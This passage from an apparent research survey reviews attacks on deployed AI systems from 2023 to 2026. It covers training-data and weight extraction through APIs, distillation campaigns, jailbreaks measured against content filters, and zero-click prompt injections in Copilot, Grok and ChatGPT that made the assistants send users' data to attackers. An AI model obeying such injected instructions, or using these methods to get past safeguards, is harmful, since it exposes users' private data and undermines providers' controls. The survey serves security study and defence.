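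The third claim is that the same defence fails wherever someone uses it. Testing this requires building the defence around another model and designing a new attack against the combination. Nasr and colleagues did something close to this when they tried Magika with a new random seed, a different architecture and different choices of bytes. Each change made attacks from a single surrogate less effective, but an attacker with more surrogates at least partly overcame each one. Zou and colleagues relied on the same idea when they predicted that Claude's content filter would fail because every similar detector for altered images had failed. They also got past the filter at least once, but didn't measure how often it could be done.

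If a defence fails in the laboratory, a company using the same design has good reason to worry, even when the laboratory's attack text has no effect on its product. An attacker would still have to repeat the work against that product, which means sending it queries unless they have its weights or a close copy.

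## 2023 to 2026: information extracted from commercial models by ordinary customers

A customer may query a commercial model to learn about the model itself rather than to get a forbidden answer. Providers keep their training data and weights secret, but every answer depends on both. Since 2023, researchers have recovered passages of training data and parts of some models' weights through the interfaces customers use. US companies and agencies have also accused Chinese competitors of copying American models' abilities on a large scale.

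### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of that text an attacker could recover without having the training data.

The researchers began with nine open models whose developers had published the training data as well as the weights. They generated a billion tokens from each model and searched its training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They set that minimum by comparing news articles with older training datasets, where they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubling that length. Memorised text made up between 0.16 and 1.44 per cent of the models' output.

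Researchers who have the training data can also run a stronger test, in which they give the model the start of a training passage and check whether it supplies the rest. On one open model, GPT-Neo 6B, this test had identified 5,010 memorised passages in a sample. An attack that used no training data recovered 1,799 of them, or 36 per cent, and another 618 that the test had missed. Earlier researchers had confirmed only about 600 memorised examples from OpenAI's GPT-2, largely because they had to look up each one by hand, so their count understated how much the attacks had extracted.

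ChatGPT was harder to attack than open models because its training data was secret, it answered as a chatbot instead of continuing a text, and OpenAI had probably trained it not to repeat its sources. The attack that worked on open models extracted almost nothing from it. Nasr and colleagues then found an unusual kind of prompt that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and sometimes output training text. With $200 worth of queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, they recovered over 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorised details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in 16.9 per cent of them.

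| Model | What outsiders had | Where the team looked for matches | Share of output memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | Weights and training data | The training data | 1.438% |
| GPT-Neo 6B | Weights and training data | The training data | 0.220% |
| LLaMA 65B | Weights | Public web text | 0.789% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Queries | Public web text | 0.852% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older attack | Queries | Public web text | 0.02% |
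| GPT-3.5 Turbo, new attack | Queries | Public web text | About 150 times as much |

For the models with secret training data, the team checked the outputs against nine terabytes of text from four public datasets. A long exact match almost certainly means that the model memorised the passage, but the search misses anything outside those datasets. The researchers also looked up 494 ChatGPT outputs on Google by hand and found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their own collection. Neither method could show whether ChatGPT had memorised private documents, because both searched only public text.

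The $200 covers only the queries. Checking the matches and running the paper's other searches took three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores. Nasr and colleagues estimated that a richer attacker could recover about a gigabyte, but this assumes that ChatGPT would run out of new memorised text as slowly as GPT-Neo 6B did.

The stronger test would also have failed to reveal the problem. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from it, and it completed only 3.5 per cent of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related but less conversational model, completed 75 per cent. The chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. OpenAI could have directly tested the original model from before that training, which no customer could do.

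The team first noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 and realised on 31 July that some of the output was training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. Other people had noticed the same behaviour in early August without recognising the text as training data. OpenAI worked with the researchers on a fix, and SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked.

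In a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team argued that blocking one kind of prompt stops an exploit but leaves the vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised the text. Later results support this. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, recovered thousands of training examples with two new attacks. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts, not all successful, to recover whole books from four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when asked to continue a book's opening, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak.

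### The width of a secret model

Tramèr and colleagues copied small models exactly in 2016, but their equations don't work on a large language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered only the last layer of two OpenAI models. This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about a commercial language model's weights through its API.

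A language model turns its input into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. Its last layer then converts these into one score for each token in its vocabulary:

scores = W · g(p).

Here p is the input, g(p) is the list of h numbers, and W is a table of weights with one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary is much larger than the width, h. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192.

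Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same h columns. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, and its last layer turns the numbers (a, b) into the scores (a, b, a + b, a − b, 2a). One input gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 2) and another gives (0, 1, 1, −1, 0). A third gives (3, 2, 5, 1, 6), which is three times the first list plus twice the second. Every further list is also a mixture of the first two. Someone who sees only the scores can conclude that the width is 2, because only two of the lists are independent.

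On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this count gave 2,047. On GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, which Carlini and colleagues traced to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions. An attacker can also recover W from the same lists of scores, but only in a scrambled form, multiplied by an unknown h-by-h table of numbers.

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned every score. Some returned probabilities for the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens, a setting known as logit bias. Customers could combine these features to reconstruct the remaining scores. OpenAI allowed the researchers to test five of its models.

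| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

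OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the three models marked as estimates, and they deleted the data they had collected.

The attacks are cheap but require enormous numbers of queries. OpenAI had agreed to the test, so the result doesn't show whether a stranger could have sent millions of such queries without anyone intervening. The stolen layer is also a small part of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. They also saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, because the earlier layers aren't linear.

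### Access as a product decision

The team notified the affected providers in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' use of token probabilities and logit bias in the same query. The attack remained possible but became more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both features made it about ten times cheaper, so the $2,000 estimate would rise to roughly $20,000. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and the attack had never worked on its models.

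The same customer, with the same account, therefore had less grey-box access in March 2024 than in February. Access could also increase. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned no token probabilities when Nasr and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper, but by January 2024 a newer version returned enough for the attack on its last layer. A statement that an attack needs only "API access" is therefore incomplete without the provider, the settings and the date.

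Providers also decide whether to offer fine-tuning. In the 2025 work on training data, fine-tuning a chat model to continue text undid some of its safety training and made it possible to recover particular passages. A provider can close the service, screen customers' training examples or offer it only to customers it trusts, but the developer of an open-weight model can't take back downloaded copies.

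Withdrawing a feature also affects honest customers. Software developers use logit bias to keep a model's output within a required format. Token probabilities help them check whether a provider has altered a model without telling anyone. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* explains that small changes in the probabilities can reveal such an alteration, and the check needs only one token of output at a time. A company that hides the probabilities to protect its weights therefore makes its own unannounced changes harder to detect.

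### Copying abilities from ordinary answers

A competitor can acquire a model's abilities from its answers, without token probabilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) points out that some distillation methods are also model extraction methods, because they use only the teacher's outputs.

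Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish a copy's accuracy, meaning how well it does the task, from its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the original. The attackers who fooled MetaMind's digit recogniser in 2016 needed a surrogate that made similar errors. A competitor wants accuracy and would rather not reproduce the original's errors. No provider can prevent this kind of copying by removing a feature, because the copy is made from the answers the provider sells.

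Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying its model Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

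Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, traces of the infrastructure used and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It expressed high confidence in them but published totals and descriptions rather than records that outsiders could check. Anthropic also has an interest in the attributions because it competes with the three companies and supports export controls on AI chips, which it argued the campaigns justified.

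US security agencies made a broader accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

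Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two American models came out in August and September of that year. DeepSeek later updated V3, which might explain part of the discrepancy. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can run without OpenAI's servers. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory's lists of which models each company copied, but they don't refute its general accusation, which agrees with Anthropic's on three of the companies.

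### The dispute over how much copying explains

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters article from 17 November, draws on more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Some of the copying it describes was public. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported training a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 10,750 examples, which they made by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and having another OpenAI model translate them. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Neither the university nor Alibaba responded to Reuters.

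Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, so a customer who does this may be breaking a contract. Using fake accounts and evading regional limits are separate accusations, and a published paper that acknowledges using GPT-4 is not evidence of either.

At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they were open to acting against cases of theft but made no concrete commitments. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but contain no instruction to copy American models.

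The same US official said that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power.

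The published numbers can't settle this, because they measure how much the companies asked, not how much the answers improved their models. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, which seems too few to be the core of a development strategy, though the agencies say it also copied other companies' models. But the Shanghai researchers thought 5,000 well-chosen answers were worth collecting. A convincing estimate would require comparing similar models trained with and without the copied answers, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies offered such a comparison.

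### Thousands of accounts, one attacker

Anthropic's figures suggest that an attacker can hide well by dividing queries among many users, as Papernot and colleagues predicted in 2016. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy software developer might have in normal work.

Suppose a company wants 12 million answers in 60 days, or 200,000 a day. That many requests from one account would be obvious, but the company could spread them across 20,000 accounts. Each account would then send 10 requests a day, fewer than many honest customers send, so a per-account limit low enough to stop the company would also stop those customers.

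A content filter would not help either, because each request can be harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The company became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A threat model for distillation therefore has to treat the whole organisation as the attacker and add up the queries from all its accounts. Researchers have seldom done this. Oliynyk and colleagues compared 47 papers on copying image classifiers by the attacker's data, the outputs returned, the attacker's knowledge of the model's design and the number of queries, but not by the number of accounts. Few of the papers had stated a threat model.

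Even one provider's records may show only part of the activity. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies spread their requests over several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, some of which automatically hide information about the user. The agencies recommend that these businesses compare what they see. Anthropic reports sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

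Carlini and colleagues considered pooling customers' queries as a defense against the theft of a model's last layer, but warned that this could create serious privacy risks. They added that attackers had often defeated earlier systems for detecting suspicious queries.

Mistakes could also be hard for customers to notice. The agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the copied data less useful. But Anthropic found one network that controlled more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If a provider wrongly flagged one of these customers, the customer would get worse answers without being told why.

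## 2023 to 2026: attacks on the application around the model

A company that uses thousands of accounts to copy a model only sends it prompts. Other attackers target the software that connects a model to its users, their files and the web. That software can block attacks or create new openings for them, so tests of the model alone overstate some risks and miss others.

### Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products

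Microsoft set up a team in 2018 to attack its own AI systems and find their weaknesses before real attackers did, a practice known as red teaming. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. Some were models that customers reach through a cloud service, and others were applications built around a model, such as the assistants Microsoft calls copilots.

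Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every attack in five parts: the system tested, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques that actor uses, the weakness those techniques exploit, and the impact. They apply this scheme to five cases.

| System | Actor | Technique | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that accepts images and text | Malicious user | Jailbreak through the image input | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
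| Language model connected to speech software | Scammer | Jailbreak | Insufficient safety training | Victims lose money or have their identity stolen |
| Chatbot | User in distress | Conversations about depression or self-harm | Poor safety training | Harm to the user's mental health |
| Image generator | Average user | Ordinary prompts that don't mention gender | Bias in the model | Stereotyped pictures |
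| Video-processing application | Malicious user | Harmful video file | Outdated software component | Access to internal systems |

Two of the five actors mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues include such users deliberately, and argue that a harmful answer is probably worse when it reaches somebody who wasn't trying to get one. In the video case, the application used an old version of a common video program with a well-known type of flaw. The flaw didn't depend on the AI model's behaviour, so nobody could have found it by testing the model. The application's developers fixed the problem by updating the video program and cutting it off from the network.

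Unlike the NIST taxonomy, Microsoft's scheme has no heading for the attacker's knowledge, and neither has one for the attacker's resources. Microsoft's scheme records access only under techniques, where four of the five cases list the use of an API, so readers have to infer whether an attack was white-box or black-box. However, the scheme names the weakness, so developers know what to repair, and it can also describe unintended failures.

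The team plans an operation by working backwards from the possible impact. The same language model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patients' records in another, so it is hard to judge from the model's behaviour alone how much damage a failure would do.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. In the first case, the model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers used the image input. In another operation, the testers combined several handwritten prompt injections to extract private user data from an application. Gradient methods need a lot of computing and usually the model's weights, which most commercial systems don't provide, and they attack only one component of a larger system. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that jailbreaking most models is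 cheap, so real attackers seldom need an expensive method.

A simple technique in this sense can still be automated. The team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that sends large numbers of prompts, varies them and scores the answers, sometimes with one language model attacking another. PyRIT also helps testers estimate how often a failure occurs, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

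The evidence for the comparison with gradient methods is thin. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how often the team tried them, and give no success rates for either kind of attack. A direct comparison would have been possible, because Microsoft develops the Phi-3 language models and has their weights. Part of their evidence comes from the 100 phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, so the two papers are not fully independent. All the experience comes from one company's products and one team's choices about what to test. That experience does show that skilled testers kept finding serious weaknesses without computing gradients, a narrower claim that is still important for anybody defending a product.

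### Jailbreaks that meet a filter

Most jailbreak researchers send prompts straight to the model and judge the answers. In a product, a filter may also check the prompt and the answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured how much difference such filters make. They collected 417 harmful requests from existing test sets and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They tried ten published attacks on five open-weight models and two from OpenAI, though not every attack on every model. They then ran the prompts and answers through six filters and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful.

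One of the attacks, AutoDAN, automatically improves jailbreak prompts over many rounds by altering and recombining the best ones. Without a filter, it succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. OpenAI's moderation service caught 49 per cent of AutoDAN's prompts and 47 per cent of the answers, and 37 per cent of the attempts passed both checks.

These three figures are consistent. If 37 per cent passed, the service caught 63 per cent at one or both stages. The two detection rates add up to 96 per cent, so 33 per cent must have been caught at both stages. That leaves 16 per cent caught only at the input and 14 per cent only at the output.

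The 37 per cent is not yet a success rate, because Xin and colleagues counted every attempt that passed, including those that got a harmless answer. Out of 417 attempts, about 409 succeeded on the bare model and 8 failed, while about 154 passed the filter. If all 154 were successful attacks, the success rate for the whole system would be 37 per cent. If all 8 failures were among them, only 146 harmful answers would have reached the attacker, or 35 per cent. In general, where s is the success rate on the bare model and p is the share of attempts that pass the filter,

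max(0, s + p − 1) ≤ success rate for the whole system ≤ min(s, p).

Somebody who quoted only the 98 per cent would therefore overstate the danger of this attack to the filtered system nearly threefold.

The range isn't always so narrow. On Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN succeeded 17 per cent of the time without a filter, and 57 per cent of its attempts passed OpenAI's service. The whole system's success rate must therefore lie between 0 and 17 per cent, and most of the attempts that passed had already failed to get a harmful answer. Reading the 57 per cent as a success rate would wrongly suggest that the filter had made the model less safe.

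The choice of filter made a large difference. The table below gives the results for AutoDAN on Mistral 7B with the five filters that check both prompts and answers. The last column comes from a separate test on the harmless requests.

| Filter | Prompts caught | Answers caught | Attempts that passed both | Possible success rate for the whole system | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
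| OpenAI's moderation service | 49% | 47% | 37% | 35–37% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 67% | 81% | 13% | 11–13% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 34% | 14% | 57% | 55–57% | 6% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter | 23% | 86% | 5% | 3–5% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged every attack, but the last column shows that it also flagged every harmless request, so no company could sell a product that relied on it. Xin and colleagues point out this fault, yet they still cite PromptGuard, along with o3, to support their conclusion that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. o3 is stronger evidence because it usually let through fewer than 10 per cent of attempts, but it took about 250 times as long as LlamaGuard and cost about one cent per check.

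Even a modest rate of false alarms matters because most customers aren't attackers. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests on sensitive topics, of which 1,000 are harmful. LlamaGuard caught 96 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests, so it would catch 960 of these. It would also wrongly flag 6 per cent of the other 99,000, or 5,940. About six in seven blocked requests would come from honest users. The rate of false alarms should be lower on everyday topics, since Xin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

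Checking the answer as well as the prompt helps when an attacker has disguised the question. CodeChameleon, which disguises questions this way, succeeded 71 per cent of the time on GPT-4o without a filter. OpenAI's service caught only 10 per cent of its prompts but 59 per cent of the answers, presumably because the answers were easier to recognise than the questions. Yet the same service did little to stop forum jailbreaks when Shen and colleagues used it to check answers in 2023. The two experiments used different attacks and models, so a filter's benefit in one experiment is a poor guide to its benefit in another.

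Some other rows in the results contain errors. For the PAIR attack on GPT-4 Turbo, Xin and colleagues report that OpenAI's service caught 57 per cent of prompts and that 50 per cent of attempts passed both checks, but at most 43 per cent could have passed. The table's AutoDAN figures have no such contradiction.

A more important limitation is that most of these attacks were designed to beat a model's safety training, not a filter. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that ReNeLLM, an attack that makes harmful requests look more natural, did better against some filters. Their tests measured how well filters stop existing jailbreaks, which is useful because many people copy jailbreaks instead of writing them, but not how well the filters would stop attacks designed against a known defence. The researchers also assembled the filtered systems themselves, so the tests left out account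 rules and anything else a company might add.

### EchoLeak and the cost of a connected inbox

A model tested alone can also look safer than the product built on it. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, documents and other company data. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

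The attacker needed no account and no access to the model. The employee didn't have to click on anything, so security researchers call the attack "zero-click". Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attacker could extract any data in Copilot's context, which is the material available to the model while it prepared an answer. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

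Greshake and colleagues had made a mock email assistant obey an outsider's message in 2023, but Copilot was a commercial product with defences against this kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack on Copilot combined several bypasses, including one that evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections.

A standard jailbreak test would not have found EchoLeak. Such a test checks whether the model refuses requests for harmful content, but the attacker wanted ordinary business information that Copilot was supposed to read. The damage came from sending that information to the attacker. Even a tester with the model's weights would have missed the attack if the test didn't include an inbox and a way for data to leave.

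Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had seen similar attacks in about a dozen products. He argues that attackers can steal data when a system has access to private data, reads text in which strangers can put malicious instructions, and can send information out. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents this kind of theft. A language model running alone on a researcher's computer has none of them unless the researcher adds them.

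Bullwinkel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their work at Microsoft. They advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, including any private information in its input. Better training can make this rarer, but they don't expect it to remove the risk. A developer who accepts this advice has to limit what the output can do, for example by controlling where the application can send it.

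In another attack, an eavesdropper who could watch the encrypted traffic between users and GPT-4 or Microsoft Copilot could reconstruct many of the answers and infer what people had discussed. Safety training would not have prevented this, because the attack didn't exploit a weakness in the model. The companies had to change how they transmitted the data.

### The same method against Grok and Gemini

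In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker needed only to control a web page. If a user asked Grok to summarise that page, instructions hidden in it could make Grok send the user's conversation to the attacker. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes the theft of full chat histories without a click. The attack could also reveal the user's name, approximate location and subscription level, according to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026), a blog post on Adversa's findings.

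The AI Downside reports a success rate of roughly 40 per cent in about 20 attempts. If 8 of 20 attempts succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be between about 22 and 61 per cent. The attack is serious even at the low end, because many people can ask Grok to summarise the same web page. At 40 per cent, it would succeed against about 40 of every 100 who did.

xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, as Adversa's researcher Rony Utevsky told The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. He tried twice more in August. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, did not reply to The Register.

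Adversa used the same method on Google's Gemini but assumed a different attacker. In the Grok attack, an outsider stole information from an honest user, whereas the attacker on Gemini was the user, who wanted content that the model would normally refuse to produce. The Gemini demonstration was therefore a jailbreak and did not expose anybody's data. Reporting that the method "works on Grok and Gemini" combines two quite different risks.

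The difference also affected how the findings reached the companies. Adversa reported the Grok attack as a security flaw, but didn't tell Google about the jailbreak because Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability reporting programme. The jailbreak nevertheless became much less successful on Gemini by August. Utevsky suggested that Google had updated its filters, changed the model, or both. An outsider can't tell which, and so can't tell whether Google was responding to such attacks or the improvement was a side effect of an ordinary update.

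### A flaw beside ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI tried to limit data theft by restricting how data could leave ChatGPT. In February 2026 it introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, for organisations on certain plans, and in June it began offering the setting to personal accounts. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the setting turns off or restricts features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world. For example, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network while it browses.

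Lockdown Mode applies the same restrictions to every conversation, whereas a content filter has to recognise an attack before it can block it. A malicious instruction may still influence the model, but the restrictions should prevent the model from sending data to the attacker. They also remove some of ChatGPT's most useful features, including live browsing and agent mode. OpenAI intended the setting for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives, and said that most users didn't need it.

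Willison (2026) inferred from this that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief. This seems fair. OpenAI also put an "Elevated Risk" label on some network features because the industry's safeguards did not yet fully address the dangers. When OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, it may mean that few attackers would target them, not that the default settings would stop an attacker who did.

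The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that, even with Lockdown Mode on, data might escape through connected apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques.

The security company Check Point then found a way around Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes the flaw, which was in a feature that displays web pages inside a chat. An attack could start from a malicious prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that somebody has configured for others to use). The attacker could then obtain messages from the victim's chat, and in the desktop application the victim didn't have to click on anything. The attacker could also use the flaw to show a fake ChatGPT update that led to malware.

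The flaw was in how the application handled web content, an old problem in software security, and a different language model would not have fixed it. OpenAI repaired it on its servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. The Hacker News also reports that another company, Parameter Labs, had found a separate flaw in the same feature. That flaw let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account after the victim opened a shared conversation and, in some cases, clicked once.

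Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a different, earlier leak, through a hidden connection to the internet from the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. One malicious prompt could make a normal conversation leak messages and uploaded files. OpenAI fixed this leak months before it fixed the flaw that defeated Lockdown Mode. Each fix closed one route for data to escape, but an application with many features may have others that nobody has found yet.

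These attacks on Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT required knowledge of the product, which an attacker could gain by practising on their own account, but none required the model's weights. "One email" or "one web page" therefore describes only what reaches the victim. A threat model should also include the work needed to develop the attack.

### What is known about victims

Aim Labs, Adversa and Check Point showed that the attacks were possible, but companies differ in how much they have said about whether anybody used them against real people. Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use of the earlier ChatGPT leak.

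| Product and finder | Provider's response | Known victims | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, Aim Labs | Told in January 2025; completed the fix in May | None, according to Microsoft | Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media |
| ChatGPT's environment for running code, Check Point | Fixed on 20 February 2026 | No evidence of any | The Hacker News |
| Grok, Adversa AI | Told on 3 June 2026; the attack still worked on 19 August | None reported | The Register |
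| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode, Check Point | Fixed on 18 September 2026 | None reported | The Hacker News |

These statements deserve some weight because the provider runs the product and can search its own records. But outsiders can't check the search, and the provider has an interest in reporting that nobody was harmed. Customers may have no useful records. In June 2025, the security company Radware told OpenAI about ShadowLeak, another zero-click flaw in ChatGPT. Radware's researchers wrote in a report quoted by The Record that the flaw leaves no evidence at the network level, so a company whose data had been stolen this way could have checked its network logs and found nothing.

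The Grok case is more debatable because Adversa published its findings on 20 August 2026, when the attack apparently still worked. By publishing, Adversa warned users who might otherwise have trusted Grok with a suspicious page, but it also alerted potential attackers to the weakness. It had waited 78 days, slightly less than the customary 90.

In November 2026, *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reported that a flaw in another Grok product, the coding agent Grok Build, had allowed sensitive data to leak from thousands of users, including the company that makes it. This is stronger evidence of actual exposure than a demonstration on a researcher's own account, although leaked data is not always misused.

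## 2025 and 2026: deployed safeguards tested from the outside

Aim Labs, Check Point and Adversa chose their own targets. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and the British government also paid outsiders to attack safeguards, and recorded the time, money and skill the attacks took. These records are more useful than knowing whether a safeguard failed, because most of them did at some point.

### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

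Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are content filters made from language models. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model writes from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the first version, one classifier read the customer's prompt and a second read the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway through.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. They define these as prompting approaches, possibly automated, that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in one field and obtain highly detailed, specific harmful information. They are concerned about beginners trying to make chemical or biological weapons, who need correct help with many steps and can't recognise a wrong answer.

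Tests for universal jailbreaks look at whether an attacker can get answers to most questions, rather than just one, because a harmful process can have many steps. Suppose an attacker needs detailed answers about ten steps and has an independent 60 per cent chance of getting each one. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. But an attacker who already knows nine of the steps needs only one answer, and a test for universal jailbreaks doesn't measure the risk from that attacker.

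Anthropic ran two separate tests with human attackers, and people often mix up their figures.

| | Invited bounty programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Two months, before February 2025 | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours, with over 300,000 chats |
| Task | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
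| Reward offered | Up to $15,000 per report | From 5 February, $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

In the bounty programme, participants had black-box access and a description of the system's design. A language model compared the answers they obtained with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well for relevant detail. None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, and nine passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed more than five questions, and no participant passed more than six across all their reports.

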